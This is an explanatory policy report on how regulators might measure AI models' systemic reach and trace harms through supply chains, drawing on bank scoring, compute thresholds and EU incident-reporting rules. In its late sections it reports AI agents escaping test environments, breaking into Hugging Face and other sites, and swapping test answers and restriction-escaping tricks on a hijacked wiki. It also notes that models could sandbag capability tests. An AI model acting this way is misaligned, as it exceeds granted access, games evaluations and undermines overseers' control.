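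Suppose 20 funds each hold €1 billion of a bond, and each fund's model produces a signal to sell everything on one day in 20. If the models are independent, about one fund sells on a typical day, and buyers can easily absorb €1 billion. If all the funds follow the same model, no fund sells on 19 days out of 20, and on the other day they all try to sell, for a total of €20 billion. Average daily sales are the same in both cases, but the price may collapse on the day all the funds sell together.

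A falling price can then lead the model to advise other investors to sell. Herding therefore resembles a banking crisis more than most of the harms the AI Act covers do.

Markets can also lead models that initially make the same choices to diverge. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models make the shippers' decisions. The models began in extreme agreement, but whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on which models took part. Prices, capacities and ratings in the simulation all responded to the shippers' choices. When a popular haulier raises its prices, customers have a reason to look elsewhere, but in a bond market, a falling price may frighten more holders into selling.

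*When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for differing, while human players' choices became more varied. If the same holds for trading, 20 large funds using the same model could do a great deal of damage. They would add only 20 to the AI Act's count of business users, which has a threshold of 10,000.

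## Measures other than user counts

After 2008, bank supervisors had the same problem as a regulator who counts those 20 funds. A bank's number of customers is a poor guide to what would happen if it failed, so supervisors built a score from other measures.

### How supervisors score the largest banks

The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree common standards, scores the world's largest banks every year. Those above a cutoff count as "global systemically important banks" and must be able to absorb larger losses before they fail. The current method, in force since January 2021, stands in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*. It gives five categories a weight of 20% each:

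- **Size**, meaning roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised.
- **Interconnectedness**, which covers what the bank owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability**, or how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's work, judged by its payments, custody of assets, underwriting and trading.
- **Complexity**, since some contracts and assets take a long time to value or unwind.
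- **Cross-border activity**, the bank's claims and debts outside its home country.

The categories contain 13 indicators. Each is the bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of total exposures scores 300 for size. Supervisors average the indicators within each category and then average the five categories. The cutoff for the group is 130. A bank with 3% of the total for size and 1% for each of the other four categories scores (300 + 4 × 100) ÷ 5, or 140, so it is included.

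The score is designed to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely the failure is. A carefully run bank therefore scores the same as a reckless one with the same balance sheet. Supervisors can also add a bank below the cutoff to the list, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. The Committee publishes the cutoff and the sample totals, so any bank can work out how a change in its business would affect its score. Annex XIII gives no weights, so a model provider cannot do the same, as Carey complained.

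### The same score for two models

Suppose the AI Office applied the method to two invented models. Plover is the free chatbot model with 60 million users. Avocet has only 300 business customers, but they include hospital groups that use it to sort emergency patients and payment companies that use it to screen transfers for fraud. The indicators below are one guess at what the bank categories might mean for a model, and the shares are also invented.

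| Category | Indicator, as a share of the EU total | Plover | Avocet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Requests answered | 9% (900) | 0.1% (10) |
| Cross-border activity | Requests from outside the developer's home country | 8% (800) | 0.2% (20) |
| Interconnectedness | Products and other models built on it | 0.5% (50) | 1% (100) |
| Substitutability | Essential services that could not switch models within a day | 0.2% (20) | 30% (3,000) |
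| Complexity | Work needed to replace it in existing products | 0.3% (30) | 2% (200) |
| **Score** | | **360** | **666** |

Avocet would rank very low on a user count, but here it scores nearly twice as high as Plover. Almost all of its score comes from substitutability, a category that the Basel Committee's actual method caps at 500 points. The Committee applies the cap because it found in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. With the cap, Avocet's score falls to 166, less than half of Plover's.

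The Committee hopes to remove the cap once it finds a better way to measure substitutability. Applying the cap to models would be a mistake, since it would suppress information about substitutability that a user count lacks.

The data would be harder to collect for models than for banks. Banks report amounts of money from their accounts, and these are directly comparable. Requests to a model vary in importance, since one may be a joke and the next a decision about a patient. To fill in the substitutability row, someone would have to ask each hospital how quickly it could switch models, and few hospitals will have tried.

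A score calculated as a share of a total also depends on everyone else's figures. The Basel Committee notes that when one bank corrects its data, every bank's score changes. A worse problem in a fast-growing market is that shares don't measure overall growth. If every hospital in Europe doubled its reliance on every model, all the scores would stay the same. A regulator concerned with the level of dependence, and not just the ranking, would need an absolute figure as well, such as the number of emergency departments that could not work normally without a given model.

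### Suppliers that banks cannot do without

Financial regulators also designate technology companies, using information from the companies' customers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services. Three EU authorities started from these registers when they chose the first "critical" suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the criteria include a supplier's systemic importance, its part in essential financial activities and whether suitable alternatives exist. There is no formula for assessing the availability of alternatives.

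The authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that some AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. Business Quarter found no timetable.

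In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", generally on the advice of the financial regulators. It bases the decision on whether a supplier's failure or disruption could affect the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. By statute, it must consider how much the supplier's services matter to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them.

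The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the UK arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon make models, but the oversight covers only the systemic services they supply to the financial sector.

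In January 2026 a committee of MPs recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). After the Treasury announced its designations in July, the committee's chair welcomed those of cloud providers and left AI firms for a later date. The Treasury wants to keep the list short.

The dependence is growing. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of these bought-in systems, against 77% for systems built in-house (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This complicates any method that starts from the customers, since a payment company may know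 as little about Avocet as the employer in Ghent does about Heron.

Even so, asking customers is the most promising idea in either regime, because only they know what would stop working if a model became unavailable. The AI Office could ask hospitals, grid operators and banks which models their essential services depend on and how long they could manage without each one. It might learn more about Avocet from a hundred careful answers than from a monthly count from every host in Europe.

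The financial regimes address only part of the problem. They cover Avocet's payment companies but not its hospitals. They also focus on resilience, which mostly means keeping a service running and recovering quickly when it stops. If Avocet never went offline, it could be highly resilient in this sense even while it quietly flagged honest customers with foreign names as fraudsters.

### Compute, revenue and users in AI laws

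AI laws mostly use proxies that developers can check in their own records. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers above that threshold have some duties regardless of size, but the heavier ones, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

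The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law and adopt that law's revenue threshold of $500 million. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

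South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the only one of these laws outside the EU that uses a user count. Its safety duties depend on computation and again start at 10^26 operations. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three thresholds in the act's enforcement decree, one of which is the user count.

| Law | Training computation | Company size | Users |
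|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No threshold | One of seven criteria for designation |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million, for the heavier duties | No threshold |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million | No threshold |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, for safety duties | Total revenue of 1 trillion won, or 10 billion won from AI services, for a representative | 1 million a day in Korea, for a representative |

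In Korea, then, user counts affect whether the authorities have a local contact, but not whether a model is classed as dangerous. Because this use is so limited, an error of 12% like Dunlin's would do little harm.

Heron, at 3 × 10^25 operations, is on the upper level in the EU and below the line everywhere else in the table.

Revenue is a reasonable test of who can afford compliance but a weak measure of danger. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and substantial investment could train a model using well over 10^26 operations and escape California's heavier duties for a year or more. A company that gives its weights away may earn nothing from a model that half of Europe's hospitals run. Counting affiliates' revenue does close one loophole, since a large technology company could otherwise put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

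### The case for counting computation

A developer can estimate how much computation a model will take before training starts. Aldermoor could work out Heron's 3 × 10^25 operations from the model's planned size and the 25 trillion tokens of text it meant to use. User counts, benchmark results and incident reports don't exist at that point. If the danger is that someone steals or misuses the model in its first week, a measure that is only available later is of little help.

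An outsider can also check the figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Suppose Aldermoor rented 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed. They would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day and need 87 days to train Heron. If Aldermoor declared 8 × 10^24 operations, which would take about 23 days, but the cloud company's invoices showed three months of rental, the AI Office would have reason to question the declaration.

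Training compute also takes little effort to check for developers below the threshold, because a small firm can establish in an afternoon that it is nowhere near 10^25 floating-point operations.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known version of this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, and that it is the best available metric for an initial filter. But they would use it only as a filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, which should then determine the developer's obligations. The AI Act goes further, since crossing 10^25 floating-point operations triggers all the upper-tier duties unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

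### The case against it

Developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation required halved every year, a model as capable as Heron would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations after one year and 7.5 × 10^24 after two. It would then fall under the EU threshold while being just as dangerous. Meyers and colleagues point to distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models as ways to reduce the computation needed, and question whether training computation is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for risk. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the criterion.

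A second difficulty is that models now do much of their computation after training. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10^11 for Heron with its 200 billion parameters. A 500-token answer therefore takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If Heron first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many operations and may be far better, but Heron's training compute is the same in both cases. Training compute also does not reflect the abilities gained by running 1,000 copies of Heron as a team of agents.

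The most damaging objection to compute as a measure of reach and propagation is that it gives no information about deployment. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that a compute threshold may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that society hardly uses. Wren is an example of the first kind, and a research model that never leaves the laboratory would be an example of the second. Hacker and colleagues also argue that the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They point out that finance researchers trace systemic risk to interactions between institutions, whereas the AI Act bases it on the properties of a single model.

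That argument is strong against compute as a measure of systemic risk as bankers use the term, but much weaker for the dangers at the top of the Code's list. A model that can help design a virus is dangerous as soon as someone steals it, before it has been integrated into anything. The dispute over compute is therefore partly about which risks the law is meant to address, and better measurement won't settle that part.

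### Testing for capability directly

The AI Act uses computation only as a proxy for high-impact capabilities. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six external studies on general-purpose models, including one each on compute thresholds, reach and how to measure capability.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining a model's scores on existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combination that captures most of the variation between models, on the theory that one underlying ability drives most of the scores. The regulator would pick a reference model, and any model that did at least as well on the combined measure would count as having high-impact capabilities.

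Capability tests would identify an efficient model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They also have weaknesses, several of which Hobbhahn and colleagues address. Once every strong model scores 97% on a test, the scores no longer separate the frontier from last year's models, and models were already close to the maximum score on some of the suggested tests when the study appeared. The study therefore recommends updating the tests every six months and having a panel of experts choose them. A developer might also make its model underperform on purpose, whereas electricity use is hard to understate. Test results are available only after training.

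Compute works quite well as an early warning combined with testing as a check, but neither would help the AI Office find Avocet.

### Regulating the firm

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of classifying models. They would identify those companies by something like annual spending on AI research and development, and suggest a threshold of around $1 billion.

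One argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that much of what makes frontier AI safe or unsafe depends on how a company behaves. It may guard its model weights badly, or use a powerful model internally for months before releasing anything. Rules that apply to a particular model deal poorly with such behavior, and they force regulators to argue about whether each new version is a new model. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors score the whole consolidated group rather than each loan book.

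Kim and colleagues' finding on shared mistakes gives the idea some support unrelated to catastrophe. If models from one company tend to make the same errors, four of Aldermoor's models with 5 million users each may be closer to one model with 20 million than to four independent ones. A threshold applied to each model separately would not account for this.

A test based on research spending would miss a cheap model from a small firm, even if that model ended up in every payment system in Europe. Companies also have some freedom in what they count as research. Regulating the firm makes good sense, perhaps better sense than the EU's approach, if the concern is a laboratory that might build something catastrophic. But to address faults that spread through products, the regulator still needs to know which model is in which product, and a list of big spenders won't provide that.

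| Measure | When it is available | Who holds the data | How to game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training, as an estimate | The developer, and any cloud company that rents it chips | Stop just below the line, or distil a larger model | Efficiency gains, computation at the time of use, all deployment |
| Capability tests | After training | Anyone with enough access to run the tests | Underperform on purpose, or train on the test questions | Where people use the model |
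| Revenue | After the end of the year | The developer's accountants | Move income to a company outside the group | Free models and well-funded start-ups |
| Research spending | During the year, as a forecast | The developer's accountants | Book costs under another heading | Cheap models in important places |
| Bank-style score | A year or so after release | Developers, hosts and downstream firms, each with a part | Shift use elsewhere during the counting period | Growth in dependence on all models at once |
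| Customers' registers of suppliers | Once customers have signed contracts | The customers | Sell through an intermediary that does not name the model | Sectors that keep no register, and wrong answers from a service that stays online |

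## Establishing which part of the supply chain caused a harm

A supplier register can show that a hiring tool contains Heron, but not whether Heron caused the tool to rank Ines 212th. The cause could also be Siftwell's instructions to the model, the employer's settings or the software that turns CVs into plain text. To find out, someone has to trace the decision back through the supply chain, where each firm holds only part of the evidence.

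### From a rejected applicant back to the model

| Step | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | The rejections, and a judgement of which were mistaken | The employer | Nobody looks at rejected applicants again |
| Identify the system | The contract for the tool | The employer | Ines doesn't know that software ranked her |
| Identify the model version | A record of which version answered each request | Siftwell, Cumulon or Aldermoor | Siftwell's software asks for "the latest Heron" and records nothing more |
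| Recover inputs and settings | The CV, the instructions, any filters, the cut-off for interviews | All four firms, each with a part | The employer has deleted the CV |
| Reproduce the output | A working copy of the old version | Aldermoor | Aldermoor has retired it |
| Test alternatives | Other models and instructions, and CVs with known right answers | Mostly Siftwell | The firms disagree about the right answers |

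A single employer may never get past the first step. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants with foreign diplomas and 3% of other qualified applicants. If 20 qualified people with foreign diplomas apply to the company in Ghent, the tool will wrongly reject two or three of them. A 3% rate would also produce two or more wrong rejections in about one such hiring round in eight, so the company has little reason to suspect anything. Siftwell could pool results from 30 employers with 20 such applicants each and compare 72 wrong rejections with the 18 expected at a 3% rate. But that works only if the employers reassess the people they turned down, which few have a reason to do.

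Finding the CV is not enough to recover the inputs, because Siftwell's software may have dropped a table or cut the file off after two pages, and Cumulon may have added its own filter. A statement from one supplier will not settle the matter. IAPP's *The OpenAI TanStack incident*, on a security incident at OpenAI, points out that a supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, but the deployer still has to document events in its own systems.

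Evidence can also be deleted before anyone notices the harm. Data-protection rules lead employers to delete unsuccessful applicants' files once they no longer need them, often within months, but a pattern across 30 employers might take a year to emerge.

Even with the right version and the right CV, one rerun proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an investigator should run the CV many times. If Heron keeps Ines off the interview list in 90 runs out of 100, but in only 20 out of 100 when the CV has a Belgian diploma, the diploma clearly matters. Nobody can tell, though, whether Heron would have rejected her on that occasion even with a Belgian diploma. If Aldermoor has withdrawn the old version, testing the new one can show only whether the fault is still there.

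### Two faults in one tool

Suppose the investigators recover everything and find two faults. Heron often fails to recognise foreign universities, and Siftwell's instructions tell it to prefer well-known ones. The investigators run the tool on 1,000 qualified applicants with foreign diplomas, replacing one part at a time.

| Model | Instructions | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12% |
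| Replaced | Original | 4% |
| Original | Replaced | 5% |
| Replaced | Replaced | 3% |

Replacing the model alone lowers the rate of harmful rejections by 8 percentage points, and replacing the instructions alone lowers it by 7. Replacing both lowers it by 9, to 3%. The separate reductions add up to 15 because each includes the 6 points that appear only when both faults are present. On its own, Heron's fault adds 2 points to the remaining 3%, and the fault in the instructions adds 1.

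The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint effort, offers one way to split the 9 points. It considers every order in which the investigators could remove the faults and averages what each removal saves:

- Model: 8 points if they replace it first and 9 − 7 = 2 if they replace it second, for an average of **5**.
- Instructions: 7 points if they replace them first and 9 − 8 = 1 if they replace them second, for an average of **4**.

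The shares now add up to 9. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets a short list of conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total, that a part which never changes anything gets zero, and that parts which always contribute equally get equal shares. These are sensible requirements for a fair division, not facts about the hiring tool. With two faults, the rule gives each one the points it causes alone plus half of the shared 6. No experiment could show that half of those 6 points are due to Heron, because removing either fault removes all of them.

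The result also depends on how the investigators divide up the tool. Suppose Heron's fault needs both a gap in its original training data and a later stage of training that made it worse, so that fixing either one cures the model. If the investigators count these as two parts, there are three parts in all, and the rule gives 3 points to each, which makes 6 for the model and 3 for the instructions. Aldermoor's share rises by a point although the tool and the test results are the same. The choice of replacement model also matters, since a better one might have brought the rate below 4%.

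The table of test results is more useful than the shares for deciding what to repair. Replacing the model removes 8 of the 9 points, so it may not be worth arguing about the rest first. The shares are more useful for dividing a bill, ideally under a rule the firms agreed on beforehand. Someone else might reasonably assign all 6 shared points to Siftwell if Aldermoor had warned customers about foreign diplomas, or to Aldermoor if it had hidden the problem.

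The rates also don't show why any particular applicant was excluded. If neither fault ever helps an applicant, the faults together excluded 90 of the 1,000 people. Heron's fault alone would have excluded 20 of them and the instructions alone 10, but those two groups may overlap. So between 60 and 70 people were excluded only because both faults were present. To find out whether Ines was one of them, the investigators would have to run her CV through all four combinations.

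### Harms with no identifiable victim

In the hiring example, the faults account for 9 of every 12 wrong rejections in the group, so anyone wrongly rejected in that group can say there is a 75% chance that the faults were responsible.

A small shift in opinion is hard to trace to a chatbot in any individual case. Suppose a slanted chatbot raises support for a policy among its users from 40% to 41%, about the size of the effect that Velez and colleagues estimated for eight weeks of covert argument. If it never pushes anyone the other way, it is responsible for one supporter in 41, so the chance that it changed any particular supporter's mind is about 2.4%. Reading that person's conversations with the chatbot won't help much, because people also change their minds after talking to friends or watching the news, and they rarely know which influence was responsible.

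Nobody in this case has a reason to complain, so an investigation has to start from a comparison, planned in advance, between people who used the slanted version and similar people who didn't. The company that runs the chatbot could easily do this by giving a random group of users a different version, but it has little reason to publish the result. Even a convincing result would show only that the chatbot had an effect. Dividing that effect between the model and the chatbot's instructions would take another experiment, with the same arithmetic as before.

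### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to software, which is also made by many people.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem of many hands changes when the hands belong to separate organisations connected by flows of data. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see along its own chain. For the employer in Ghent, that horizon probably lies just past Siftwell, and the employer may be unable to trace a harm beyond it even if no one in the chain is hiding anything.

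For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as theirs to answer, and often thought the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. The sample is too small to establish how common this attitude is. But the attitude would help explain missing evidence, because an engineer who thinks fairness is the customer's job is unlikely to build the logs that a fairness investigation needs.

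The engineers' position has some merit. Software is built from modules so that nobody has to understand all of it, and Aldermoor's staff can't inspect every employer's hiring process. But they can label each version, keep old versions available for testing and record which version answered each request, none of which requires any knowledge of hiring.

### When linked companies run every layer

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results in public replies, and some of the images showed children. Grok's developer, xAI, had merged with X in March 2025, so linked companies ran the model, the chatbot and the platform.

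Much of the evidence trail that breaks in Ines's case was intact here. Victims could see the harm because the image often appeared under their own photograph, posted by an account called Grok. The request was usually public, and one corporate group held any further records of model versions and settings.

The harm still had joint causes. The model could make such images, users chose to request them, the chatbot's safeguards let the requests through, and the platform allowed strangers to summon Grok under anyone's picture and then spread the result. X's first response, which limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, was a rough test of these causes. Free users could still get such images from Grok's separate app, so the platform could not have been the only cause. A few days later, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in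 revealing clothing.

When one group owns the layers of the supply chain involved in a harm, it matters less to a regulator exactly how much each layer contributed, since the group can fix any of them. The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act in late January. The Digital Omnibus has since expanded the AI Act's restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes.

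Common ownership has a drawback for investigators, though. If Siftwell and Aldermoor blame each other, each has a reason to produce records that contradict the other's account, but when one group holds all the logs, nobody else in the chain has the records to dispute its account.

### What providers have to report

If Aldermoor has signed the Code of Practice, it can't avoid its incident duties by pointing out that Siftwell's instructions were also at fault, because indirect harms count too. Zacherl's edition of the Code gives deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Providers of high-risk systems, such as Siftwell, have a similar duty under Article 73 of the AI Act.

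| | Model provider, under the Code | High-risk system provider, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority |

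Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A fault that many hiring tools inherit from the same model could easily become such a breach.

The first report under the Code covers seven points, including the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in it. The company can send the eighth, the root-cause analysis, later. Suppose Aldermoor learns on 1 March that Heron contributed to unlawful discrimination by Siftwell's tool. Its first report is due by 16 March. It must then send an update with what it has learned at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If the firms resolve the problem on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July, five months after Aldermoor found out.

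The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. Aldermoor may have none of this information, because the requests went through Cumulon and the CVs stayed with the employers. Under the Code, signatories should make it easy for downstream firms and users to report incidents to the company or the authorities. But the Code binds only its signatories, and Siftwell may not want to report that its product discriminates. The 15 days don't begin until someone tells Aldermoor about the harm.

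The Code also requires monitoring after release. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the suggested methods include watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. The Code also covers "near misses", a category absent from the Act. A near miss can oblige a company to update its report on a model or reassess its whole safety framework. The monitoring methods should work fairly well for cyberattacks and other misuse that leaves public traces. They would probably miss Heron's fault, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to post about it.

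In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident for high-risk systems, along with a reporting template (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). Its examples include misclassifications and drops in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, so a tool can have an incident without going offline. Guidance was needed because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes, the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

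The high-risk rules protect evidence better than the Code does. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* also covers the need to preserve evidence. The Code requires companies to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, but that doesn't obviously include a working copy of the faulty model. OpenAI was right to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but anyone who later wanted to test how that version had affected another firm's product would have needed OpenAI to keep a copy.

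For hiring tools like the one that ranked Ines, though, the better protection doesn't begin until December 2027. Even then, Siftwell could report her case to a national authority and Aldermoor could report it separately to the AI Office. An official who read only one report might see only one of the two faults.

### Reports filed so far

The Commission has not published how many serious-incident reports it has received since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It may not have complete information. Uuk reports that in November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected.

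Most of what the public knows concerns three incidents at OpenAI. The company notified the AI Office after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It sent no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest.

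Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the third incident. Thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tricks for escaping their restrictions. Asked about it on 7 September, a Commission spokesman said, "We have indeed received an incident report" (Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also treats the report as confirmed and adds that the spokesman would not give its date. But Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both versions seem to come from the same press briefing, and the spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Hennis accepts that OpenAI reported the wiki incident but doubts that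 the law required it to, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working.

Sources also disagree about whether the duty covers models that a company is still testing. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, treats the model in the Hugging Face attack as unreleased and points out that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. However, more than one model took part, and European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the duty applies only when a released model is involved, OpenAI's obligation depended on which of its models did what, and OpenAI has most of the evidence.

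The AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Anthropic case involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare. That seems the right priority, since outsiders, not OpenAI, brought the RubyGems incident to light.

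In all of these incidents, agents broke into or took over other people's computers and websites. None involved a biased or mistaken model harming people through another firm's product, which is the kind of harm that propagation is mainly about. There may have been no such reports, or the Commission may not have mentioned them.

### Incident databases

Public databases can't yet show reliably which part of the supply chain caused a harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025, so most public records start from news coverage or volunteers.

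The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor publishes AI-generated summaries of such events. It has at least four entries for the Hugging Face attack, all from late July 2026, so counting entries would count the attack at least four times. The entries also differ on how far the attack spread. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only Hugging Face as a victim, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four other platforms.

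The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers maintain, handles duplicates better by grouping several news reports under one incident. It also lists the alleged developer of a system separately from the alleged deployer. This helps with attribution, but it leaves out the companies in between, such as the cloud company and software vendor in Heron's chain. Ines's case would get an entry only after a journalist or researcher had worked out that a model was involved.

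## Who bears the duties and the liability

In the invented hiring case, two faults caused the wrong rejections, Heron's trouble with foreign universities and Siftwell's instruction to prefer well-known ones. Under EU law, who must repair the tool is a separate question from who must compensate the people it harmed. The AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives Ines no right to compensation, so she would have to seek it under other laws.

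### What Aldermoor has to tell Siftwell

Article 53 requires the provider to give the AI Office technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. Annex XII of the Act sets out the minimum information that downstream firms must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its licence and acceptable-use policy, its size, the inputs it accepts and the type and origin of its training data.

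Test results are not among them. Suppose Aldermoor has found that Heron misreads non-European diplomas four times as often as European ones. An official can ask for that figure. Siftwell can argue that it needs the figure too, because the documents must give it a good understanding of the model's limitations. But Aldermoor might reply only that performance varies by region.

Siftwell has a stronger claim under Article 25(4), because its tool is high-risk. That provision requires a written agreement on information and technical access, and the Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in March that Parliament wanted to make breaches punishable, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

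Articles 53 and 25(4) treat open models inconsistently. Article 53 exempts most of them from the documentation duties, but the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. Under a literal reading, someone who gives away a small model could owe a written agreement to every medical software company that downloads it, including companies they have never heard of.

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes a narrower reading, in which the duty should arise only between firms that have a direct contract about the high-risk system. Information should then pass along the chain of contracts, so Siftwell would ask Cumulon, and Cumulon would ask Aldermoor. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to.

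This is more practical than requiring Siftwell to sign an agreement with every firm upstream, some of which it can't identify. An AI agent may choose a web service while running, and the service's owner won't know that a high-risk system is using it. But Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) largely doesn't address requests further up the chain. If Cumulon's contract gives it no right to Heron's test results, Cumulon can't demand them on Siftwell's behalf. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and had accepted it.

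One of his suggestions, which deals directly with propagation, is that suppliers tell customers about serious incidents in other systems that use the same component. If a competitor of Siftwell discovered the diploma fault and reported it to Aldermoor, Siftwell would hear about it without having to find it independently.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a firm takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. The same happens if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

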